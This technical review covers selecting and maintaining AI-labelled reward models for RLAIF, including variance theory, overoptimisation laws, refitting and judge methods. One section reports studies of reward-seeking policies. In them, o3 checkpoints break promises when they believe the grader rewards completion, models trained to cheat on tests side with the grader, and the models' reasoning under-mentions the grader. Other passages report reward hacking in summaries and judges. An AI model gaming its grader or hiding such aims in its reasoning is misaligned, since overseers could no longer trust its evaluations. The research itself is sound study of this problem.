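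The best-of-N result means the Llama-based reward models must have ranked the starting policy's answers well, because Tulu SFT generated all 16 answers. But best-of-N can only select from what the policy already generates, and with 16 answers it shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. PPO can move the policy much further, and the reward models may rank answers poorly when they are unlike any of the 16. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-N uses only their order. Final task scores don't show which of these problems occurred.

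### Reward models from other families

The POLAR experiments fit a strict lineage rule less well. As a baseline, Dou and colleagues ran PPO on four instruction-tuned policies with five existing reward models, most of them from a different family than the policy. The table shows how many points the policy's average over 20 benchmarks changed.

| Reward model | Starts from | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy | Qwen 2.5 32B policy |
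|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | InternLM2 Chat SFT | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | InternLM2 Chat SFT | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B | Qwen | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

The average changes are small, but scores on individual benchmarks changed a lot. Four of the five reward models roughly doubled the Llama policy's score on AlpacaEval, from 23.7 to between 48.6 and 51.7, and the fifth, WorldPM, raised it to 41.2. But with those same four, the policy got worse at coding and mathematics, and its coding score fell from 70.7 to 58.6 in the worst case. Reward models from unrelated families clearly can change a policy, but much of what this policy learned was probably a style of answering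 that AI judges like.

Starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint brought no visible advantage. Skywork-Reward 8B started from the same weights as the Llama policy but improved the Qwen 7B policy slightly more. The 27B version was trained on the same pairs but started from Gemma, and it did slightly better with all four policies. But it is also more than three times as large, which could hide a small benefit from sharing a checkpoint.

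These results conflict with RewardBench 2 only in part. The mismatched reward models improved the Tulu policy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the five in the table improved the Llama policy by 0.3 to 2.3. The averages cover different tests, so they are only roughly comparable, but in both experiments an off-the-shelf reward model did little for general ability. It remains unexplained why a shared lineage added six points for the Tulu policy and almost nothing for the Llama policy.

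One possible reason is that Meta had already trained Llama Instruct on preferences, while Tulu SFT had no preference training, so Llama Instruct may have had less to gain from ordinary preference data. It could still improve, though, because training with the 7B POLAR model, which also used reference answers, raised its average by 9.0 points.

Another possible explanation is the training data. Skywork-Reward 8B started from the right checkpoint but was trained on a general collection of pairs, much like the Skywork-only reward models in the Tulu experiment, which also did less well. A reward model may need both a related checkpoint and data that resemble the policy's prompts and responses. No experiment has varied the two separately across several policies.

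### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically how an accurate reward model can train a policy badly. Their central quantity is the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers that the policy samples independently. If the reward model gives them nearly the same score, the algorithm barely favors one over the other, so the policy hardly changes.

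Suppose a policy can give only two answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and writes the better one with probability *p*. The average reward is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). An even split gives 0.25. If 99% of the answers earn 0, the variance is 0.0099. Now let θ be the log-odds of the better answer, which training adjusts, so that *p* = σ(θ). The slope of the average reward is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\theta}=p(1-p)$$

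In this simple case the slope equals the variance, and the first update is about 25 times smaller from the lopsided start than from the even one. The slope grows slowly as the better answer becomes more common. With small steps and no KL penalty, raising the average reward by 0.25 takes about 21 times as long when the better answer starts at 1% as when it starts at 50%.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. This holds for both the reward model's scores and true quality. It is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast or useful training.

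Variance can be low because the policy almost never writes the better answer, as in the example, or because the reward model barely distinguishes the answers. Rewards of 0.45 and 0.55 at an even split have a variance of only 0.0025. If all the gaps are small to the same degree, this is easy to fix, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred. Training on soft or clamped labels mostly shrinks the scores in this way. The problem is harder when the reward model's large gaps are between kinds of answer that the policy doesn't produce. For example, a reward model that clearly separates polite answers from rude ones doesn't help a policy that is always polite.

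A reward model's accuracy does not depend on how far apart it scores the policy's likely answers. Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives those answers nearly equal scores, so that training takes arbitrarily long. Another of their reward models gives a high reward to one good answer and ranks almost everything else wrongly, yet it trains the policy quickly. For best-of-N, however, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The theory therefore allows for the difference between best-of-N selection and PPO that appeared in the RewardBench 2 runs.

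It also follows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and each of two reward models rewards a different one. A policy that sometimes writes one of these answers learns quickly from the reward model that rewards that answer and hardly at all from the other. These proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Real networks share weights between answers, so the results needed testing.

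#### Experiments with the policy's own answers

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement, so that they could measure true quality at any time. The policy was Pythia 2.8B after supervised fine-tuning. They trained five reward models from this checkpoint, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy. The other prompts kept their UltraFeedback answers, which other models had written. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but its rankings unchanged. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

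| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested the five trained models only on UltraFeedback answers would have picked the wrong one. The model trained on none of the policy's writing was the most accurate on those answers but the least accurate on the policy's own, which it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this sort trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

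After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative one is largely due to the compressed ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow at raising true quality. It did much worse than the imperfect reward models. Even the ordinary ArmoRM, which defined true quality, raised it more slowly at first than some of its imitations did.

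That early lead didn't last, because with longer training the policies trained on imitations levelled off sooner, and their true quality sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given level of quality while moving less far from the SFT model.

A second experiment used four public reward models and policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model raised true quality the most depended on the policy. The RM-Gemma-2B reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise correspondingly.

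Low reward variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models failed in the RewardBench 2 runs, if they ranked Tulu's answers correctly but gave them similar scores. Measuring the spread of their scores on Tulu's samples would show whether they did and would take little compute, but the published results don't include this measurement. Razin and colleagues' main experiment doesn't answer the question either, because all five of its trained reward models started from the policy's own checkpoint.

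GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. This enlarges small gaps, along with any noise in them, but can't help when all the answers in a group get the same reward. If each group has eight answers and a better answer appears 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain no better answer, so the policy learns nothing from them.

### What the policy starts from

A policy that starts from a weak checkpoint has more room to improve, so a large gain doesn't prove that the reward model or the AI labels were good. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that weak starting checkpoints account for most of the gains that open-source projects had reported for RLAIF. Those projects usually fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5, then used preference labels from the stronger GPT-4.

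They tested the idea on several pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. Except for Llama 7B, this typically raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But for every model, fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers with no preference training worked as well or better. When a model was first fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, training it on GPT-4's preferences added little or nothing. The results followed the same pattern when Claude supplied both the answers and the preferences.

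GPT-4 also judged these comparisons. Preference leakage is stronger for models trained on a judge's answers than for those trained on its verdicts, so the comparison may make fine-tuning look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues also didn't use a separate reward model, and all their models date from 2024 or earlier.

A toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, illustrates the mechanism. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preference labels for pairs of the student's own answers improves the student, but it still ends up worse than if it had simply imitated the teacher, because the pairs contain almost no excellent answers. Better answers in the pairs don't always help, though. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs that contained its own answers and 47.6% with pairs that contained Mistral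 7B's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Which model was trained mattered far more than which model wrote the answers.

The POLAR experiments include a similar comparison with the opposite result. Dou and colleagues had strong models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write the reference answers. Fine-tuning InternLM3 8B directly on these answers left its average score almost unchanged at 56.4, whereas reinforcement learning with the 7B POLAR model, on the same prompts and references, raised it to 63.2. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average went from 55.0 to 54.7 with fine-tuning and to 60.9 with reinforcement learning.

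Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different starting models. Sharma and colleagues used pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, a skill they could learn quickly by imitation. The models Dou and colleagues used were already trained as assistants and had little to gain from more imitation. The measures also differ. Answers like GPT-4's score well on AlpacaEval, while most of the 20 benchmarks test knowledge or skill.

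A recent study changed only the policy's start. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer customers' questions about a company's referral programme. GPT-5.5 judged the answers directly during training, so there was no separate reward model. They ran GRPO with the same reward from the off-the-shelf model and from a version fine-tuned on conversations by GPT-5.5, and tested both on 500 real requests:

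| Policy | Answers with unsupported or rule-breaking content | Responses that addressed the customer's need | Requests answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model, no training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, no GRPO | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| GRPO from the off-the-shelf model | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| GRPO from the fine-tuned model | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |

The two GRPO policies differed greatly in how often they answered, but the difference in faulty answers is too small to mean much on 500 requests. The fine-tuned model had learned to end the conversation or hand it to a person in many cases, and Stoianov and colleagues suspect that GRPO only partly undid this behavior. They trained without a KL penalty, so the objective did not keep the policy close to its starting model, yet the starting model still affected the result. They deployed the policy that had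 not been fine-tuned before GRPO, although it addressed the customer's need slightly less often.

A strong starting policy also makes reward models harder to compare. Malik and colleagues first used finished assistants to generate answers for best-of-N, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. They chose the weaker Tulu SFT model instead because its answers varied more.

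### Checks before the full run

Most of these problems appear when the reward model scores the policy's own answers, so a developer can check for them before paying for a full training run. The numbers below are reasonable starting points.

1. Take 500 prompts from the set that reinforcement learning will use, and have the starting policy write 16 answers to each at the sampling settings planned for training.
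2. Put the candidate reward models on a common scale. Score a fixed, mixed set of answers by several models, and divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on that set. Dividing by the spread on the policy's own answers would erase the difference that the test is meant to find.
3. Compute the variance of the scaled scores within each prompt, then average over prompts. Count the prompts with almost no spread and read some of their answers. If the answers really are equally good, the prompt is useless for training. If they differ in quality, the reward model is missing the difference.
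4. Draw one pair of answers per prompt and ask people, or a judge from an unrelated family, which is better. Expect lower accuracy than on a public benchmark, because two answers by one model are often close. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about two points, so small differences between candidates mean nothing.
5. Run a short pilot with the two or three best candidates, using the same prompts, KL coefficient and number of steps, and at least two random seeds. Include a reward model trained from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, even if it scored lower in the earlier steps.
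6. Fine-tune another copy of the starting policy on the AI judge's own answers to the same prompts, where the judge's licence allows it. If this simple baseline matches the pilot, the reward model is adding little.

The pilot is necessary because the Llama-based reward models would have passed a ranking check on Tulu's answers, as their best-of-N results show. It needn't take much compute. Each of Dou and colleagues' full PPO runs on a policy of 7 or 8 billion weights took 32 GPUs about 48 hours, so a pilot a tenth as long would have taken roughly 150 GPU-hours.

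During the pilot, the developer should record the reward, the KL divergence and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. If the reward hardly rises, the spread of scores is probably too small for the chosen KL coefficient, and the developer should first try rescaling them. If the reward rises but quality doesn't, the reward model is rewarding the wrong thing, and rescaling would make the problem worse. The developer should also compare candidates at the same KL divergence, since one may look better only because its larger scores pushed the policy further. A short run favours reward models that improve the policy quickly, and some of those levelled off early in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so the developer shouldn't reject a more accurate candidate just because it narrowly lost in the pilot.

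The measure of quality needs checking too. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their support agent to follow the structure of good operator replies. A GPT-5.5 judge, which agreed reasonably well with human annotators, preferred this version's answers to the final version's in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But in a nine-day trial with about 3,800 customers per version, the version the judge preferred closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the final version closed 84.4%.

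## Keeping the reward valid as the policy changes

A reward model is trained on a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers it has to score. The reward model can grow stale, meaning its scores become less accurate as the policy's answers become less like those in the preference pairs. The policy can also over-optimise by finding answers that the reward model overrates. Staleness makes this easier, but a policy can also exploit errors the reward model had from the start.

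With AI labels, the errors have two sources. If *q* is the true quality of an answer, the reward is

$$r=q+e_{\text{judge}}+e_{\text{fit}}$$

where *e*_judge is the AI judge's error and *e*_fit is the reward model's error in reproducing the judge. Staleness increases *e*_fit. Fresh labels from the same judge can reduce it again, but they leave *e*_judge as it was.

### How the failures show

The scolding and stock reassurance in Bai and colleagues' over-trained policies are signs of over-optimisation. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly called the idea false and harmful, then assured the user of their own worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more. A little warmth may well deserve a higher score, but the question didn't call for comfort. Repeating the same sentence in response to unrelated prompts is a typical symptom of over-optimisation.

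The summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiments had a smaller fault. They often ended in superfluous full stops or spaces, whether the labels came from humans or AI, and the researchers suspected reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward. A reward model computes its score at the end of the text, so a stray symbol there might raise the score while adding very little KL divergence. A program removed the symbols before people rated the summaries, so the published win rates don't reflect this fault. Several RLAIF summaries also ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post hadn't asked anything like that, and some ran sentences together. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, raters found no significant difference between RLAIF and RLHF summaries in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

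A reward model's staleness doesn't show in the text of the policy's answers. To detect it, a developer has to label new answers from the current policy and check how often the reward model agrees with the labels. High rewards deserve particular suspicion. Bai and colleagues note from their earlier work that preference scores become less calibrated at higher values, and a successful policy's answers score in that range.

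### The scaling laws

Choosing answers by their reward model score selects for the model's errors as well as for quality. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and their quality and the reward model's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will on average score 2.5 points above the mean, and half of that difference will be error. Quality still rises in this example, and it starts to fall only if the errors grow faster than quality as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

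Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Having people rate the policy at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human annotators to label the training pairs for smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. All the labels were machine-made, so the experiment is closer to RLAIF than its usual description as a study of human feedback suggests.

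The gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain over the starting policy follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where π_init is the starting policy, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log *d** = α/β − 1, where the gain is β*d**. If *s* is the ratio *d*/*d**, the gain as a share of its maximum is

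$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^{*})}=s\,(1-\ln s)$$

which no longer contains α or β. Every run that obeys the law therefore has a curve of the same shape:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% |
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the ideal divergence loses 15% of the gain, while continuing to four times the ideal loses 39%. A developer who doesn't know the ideal divergence should therefore prefer to stop early.

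The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that, as KL divergence grew, reinforcement learning both optimised and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-N, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Larger policies gained less from optimising against the reward model, but they didn't over-optimise it more. The gap between their proxy and gold scores, and the KL divergence at which their gold score peaked, were much the same as for smaller policies.

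Methods that drop the reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the proxy as given. It treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets, to estimate how much a given dataset can improve a policy.

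### Labels from one consistent judge

An AI judge is more consistent than a group of people, which could change how over-optimisation appears. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human labels 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But they did not reproduce the variability of human labels, and experiments using them could give qualitatively different results from experiments using human labels, especially on over-optimisation.

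To imitate human behaviour more closely, Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The simulator then reproduced over-optimisation and ranked 11 training methods in nearly the same order as human feedback did (a correlation of 0.98).

The random flips probably matter because they add errors that the policy can exploit. A consistent AI judge gives the reward model cleaner labels, which should reduce *e*_fit. It doesn't reduce *e*_judge, though, and if the same judge also evaluates the policy, the evaluation won't reveal that error. A win rate that never starts to fall may only show that the policy has learned the judge's preferences. Consistent labels also don't fully prevent over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues' policies still over-optimised when the gold model was a single fixed network.

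### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy could also learn something more general than favouring one stock phrase, such as how to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and counts reward models, evaluation graders and monitors among graders. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one act the same, so the reward doesn't distinguish them.

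Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more as the run progressed, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users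 and developers, changed little. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't show that a reward model trained on AI labels has the same effect. The promise test described an automated grader of checkable tasks, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. If a reward model does have this effect, refitting it won't fix the problem, because a policy that predicts its grader will also adapt to a corrected one. Højmark and colleagues expect that adding more varied training tasks alone won't be enough either. Reading the policy's written reasoning gives some warning. In tests designed to expose the behaviour, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39 to 42%.

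### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, but in Gao and colleagues' setup it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Its effect was to limit how far the policy diverged. A run with the penalty can therefore get a higher proxy score than one without it, even though the two policies are equally good at the same divergence.

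Early stopping has much the same effect without the developer having to guess a coefficient in advance, but it requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model.

### Fresh labels and a refitted reward model

The most direct remedy for staleness is to repeat the labelling. The developer pauses the run, samples new pairs from the current policy, has the judge label them, refits the reward model, and then resumes the run. Lee and colleagues call this iterative RLAIF. They describe it as time-consuming and didn't try it.

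With AI-generated labels, most of the expense comes from retraining the reward model and delaying the run rather than from labeling. At Soumik's price of a tenth of a cent per comparison, 10,000 fresh pairs cost about $10, while human labels would cost $6,700 at Lee and colleagues' estimate.

It is less certain how much refitting improves the final policy. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, a reward model trained on the policy's answers was about seven points more accurate at judging the policy's answers than one trained on other models' answers. This gives a rough idea of how much training on the policy's own answers can help, but it was measured at the start of training, before the policy had changed.

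Refitting can also cause two problems. The new reward model's scores may be on a different scale, so the developer should put both models' scores on a common scale before resuming training. And if the new dataset contains only recent answers, which may all be polite, the reward model can stop penalizing rudeness. Keeping the old pairs in the dataset helps prevent this, as does pairing some new answers with answers from earlier checkpoints.

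If the judge's preferences are flawed, new labels from it will repeat the flaw. Because their policies were harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage the judge from choosing over-reactive or accusatory responses. Behaviour seemed to improve, though they give no figures.

### Reward models that update during training

Two methods from 2026 avoid the judge and adapt the reward model using the policy's own output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's last-layer hidden states, stored while the policy processes an answer. A small attention module extracts relevant information from these states and mixes it into the representation from which the reward model computes its score. The weight on this information grows as training goes on.

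After each policy update, R2M updates only the attention module and scoring head of the reward model. It uses the reward model's own scores instead of new labels, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group of answers to a prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. An additional loss term sharpens the differences within the group, because answers become more alike late in training.

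On a test set of AI-labelled pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. The win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6% with RLOO as the training algorithm. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit. Updating only the scoring head, without the hidden states, helped somewhat in dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9%, so frequent updates alone can make results worse.

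*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that doesn't need the policy's hidden states. SAVE gives the reward model a second head that reads only the prompt and predicts the average reward of the policy's answers. It treats answers that score clearly above this prediction as positive examples and those clearly below it as negative ones. It discards answers that score close to the prediction, using a threshold that it relaxes as training proceeds. A contrastive loss then pushes the scores of positive examples further above the predicted average and those of negative examples further below it.

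SAVE raised the average over six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3, while further training on fixed preference data raised it to 76.4. With a fixed policy, SAVE reached 76.5, so more than half of the gain depended on the policy changing during training. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does, gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to groups in which all the answers are about equally good, where the loss still forces a gap between scores and the reward model learns superficial differences. Replacing the learned prediction with the group's actual average lowered the benchmark score to about 69.

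The table shows length-controlled win rates (in percent) on AlpacaEval 2 from both papers, for policies trained with GRPO. The two papers used different reward models and evaluation settings, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Tested by | Policy | Before training | Fixed reward model | R2M | SAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 29.5 | 35.6 | Not tested |
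| Huang, Xia and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.5 | 22.7 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.4 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | 50.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 |

R2M gained three to six points in its developers' tests but about one point or less in the rival paper. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, training Qwen 3 4B with a fixed reward model lowered the win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while SAVE raised it to 33.5%. A policy trained from scratch against the finished SAVE reward model reached 33.9%.

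AI judges evaluated all these dialogue policies, none of which had more than eight billion weights. A more basic concern is that the reward model is trained on labels it produces itself. If it overrates long answers, it labels a long answer as the positive example, and the next update strengthens the mistake. Both methods may help a reward model keep up with the policy, but neither uses outside information that could correct a bias from the judge.

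### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose disagreement serves as a warning. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and another answer 3.5, 2.6 and 0.8. The second answer has the higher average, 2.3 to 2.0, but the lower minimum, 0.8 to 1.9. Taking the minimum, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, discourages the policy from giving answers that only some of the models score highly. Huang, Xia and colleagues cite several studies that penalise uncertain answers in this way, including work by Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation.

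Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues showed that an ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its members share. In RLAIF, these usually include the judge's errors, because every member learns from the same labels. Using a different judge to label the data for each member might help more, but it would require a second or third round of labelling.

### Scoring with the judge directly

Direct RLAIF does without the reward model. Lee and colleagues' prompt asks the judge to rate each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10. The program reads the probability of each rating, normalises the ten values and computes

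$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8, the score is 7.1. The program then rescales this score to between −1 and 1. The probabilities give a finer signal than a written rating, which would be 7 for many answers of differing quality.

For summaries, Lee and colleagues compared this policy, trained with direct scoring, with one trained using a reward model that had learned from the same small judge's labels. People preferred the direct-scoring policy 60% to 40%, or 56% to 44% after correcting for length. Against the SFT model, the direct-scoring policy won 74% of the time and the reward-model policy won 68%. In helpful dialogue, where the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, the direct-scoring policy beat the SFT model 66% of the time.

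Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. Nothing is lost in distillation, and the judge can't go stale because it was never trained on the policy's early answers. Another explanation is that this judge had a strong position bias, which left little information in many of its averaged labels. Position bias can't affect a judge that rates one answer at a time. The advantage might therefore shrink with a stronger judge, whose comparisons are more reliable, but this test didn't include a larger judge.

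Direct scoring doesn't prevent over-optimisation. The judge stays fixed while the policy changes, and its bias toward a certain style or length directly affects the reward.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

Prompted judges aren't trained on the particular preferences they are meant to apply, and scalar reward models can fail outside their training data. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared pairs of answers and wrote several explanations per pair, each ending in a verdict. They then used DPO to train it to prefer explanations that led to the correct verdict over those that led to the wrong one. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same checkpoint.

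| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Prompted judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs from the same data | 73 to 74% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Below 78.9% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| UltraInteract (mathematics, code, logic) | Unseen pairs from the same data | About 94% | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| UltraInteract | Reasoning questions in RewardBench | Below 50% | 76.6% | 87.2% |

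On data like the training data, the scalar model did at least as well as the trained judge. On other data, the scalar model trained on UltraInteract did worse than chance on reasoning questions, even though its training data was also about reasoning. Specialised training also made the judge slightly less accurate on the other RewardBench questions, where it scored 75.0%, compared with 78.0% for the prompted judge.

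The trained judge may therefore stay accurate for longer as the policy changes. But the answers in RewardBench are only unfamiliar to the judge, whereas training pushes the policy toward answers that the judge scores too high. Mahan and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) first uses reinforcement learning on checkable questions to turn a language model into a judge. The judge then compares several of the policy's answers at once, and its verdicts serve as rewards. A judge trained on-policy, on current samples instead of a fixed collection, produced better results than one trained off-policy. It also beat prompted judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The paper reports gains over scalar reward models on mathematics, physics and instruction-following.

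*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses "on-policy" in a narrower sense, to mean training a judge on its own critiques. Su and colleagues train separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, which then teach a single judge by correcting its critiques token by token. The resulting judge scored 4.6 to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than one trained by reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once. The method doesn't give the policy's answers any special role, so it improves the judge in general but doesn't address staleness directly. It does address a flaw in the usual training, which rewards a judge for the correct verdict even if its reasoning is bad. Su and colleagues report that this kind of training on mixed subjects leads to widespread reward hacking, so the judge itself can become an over-optimised model.

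### Cost, speed and exposure

Suppose a prompt and answer together have 1,000 tokens. A scalar reward model processes them in a single pass. A judge of the same size that writes 500 tokens of reasoning processes only 1,500 tokens in total, but it takes much longer because it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. Mahan and colleagues' figures come from a majority vote over 32 written judgements, which would mean about 17,000 tokens per answer. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench.

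The cost also depends on the number of judgements. At Soumik's price, labelling 50,000 pairs for a reward model costs about $50, while judging each of a million answers during reinforcement learning costs about $1,000, and the run has to wait for the replies.

| Option | Extra work during the run | Speed | What the policy can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | None | Fastest | Errors of the judge and of the fit, which grows stale |
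| Refitting on fresh AI labels | New labels and retraining at intervals | Fast between refits | Mainly the judge's errors |
| R2M or SAVE | A small or full reward-model update at every step | Slightly to moderately slower | The judge's errors, which self-labelling may reinforce |
| Ensemble of five | Five scores per answer | Fast if they run in parallel | Errors that all members share |
| Direct scoring by probabilities | One pass of the judge per answer | Depends on the judge's size | The judge's errors, including any taste for style |
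| Judge with written reasoning | Hundreds of new tokens per answer | Slowest | The judge's errors, probably fewer of them |

A fixed reward model is reasonable for a short run in which the policy stays close to the SFT model. For longer runs, refitting is the easiest option to justify, since its labels add information from outside the reward model and cost little. Direct scoring makes sense if the judge is small or the policy writes relatively few answers.

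### What to log, and when to stop or relabel

Besides the reward and the KL divergence, a developer should log some easily computed properties of the answers at every step: average length, the share with Markdown, the share that never reach an end token, and the most common opening and closing phrases. Counting repeated closing phrases would probably have revealed both the reassurance in Bai and colleagues' policies and the stray full stops in Lee and colleagues' summaries.

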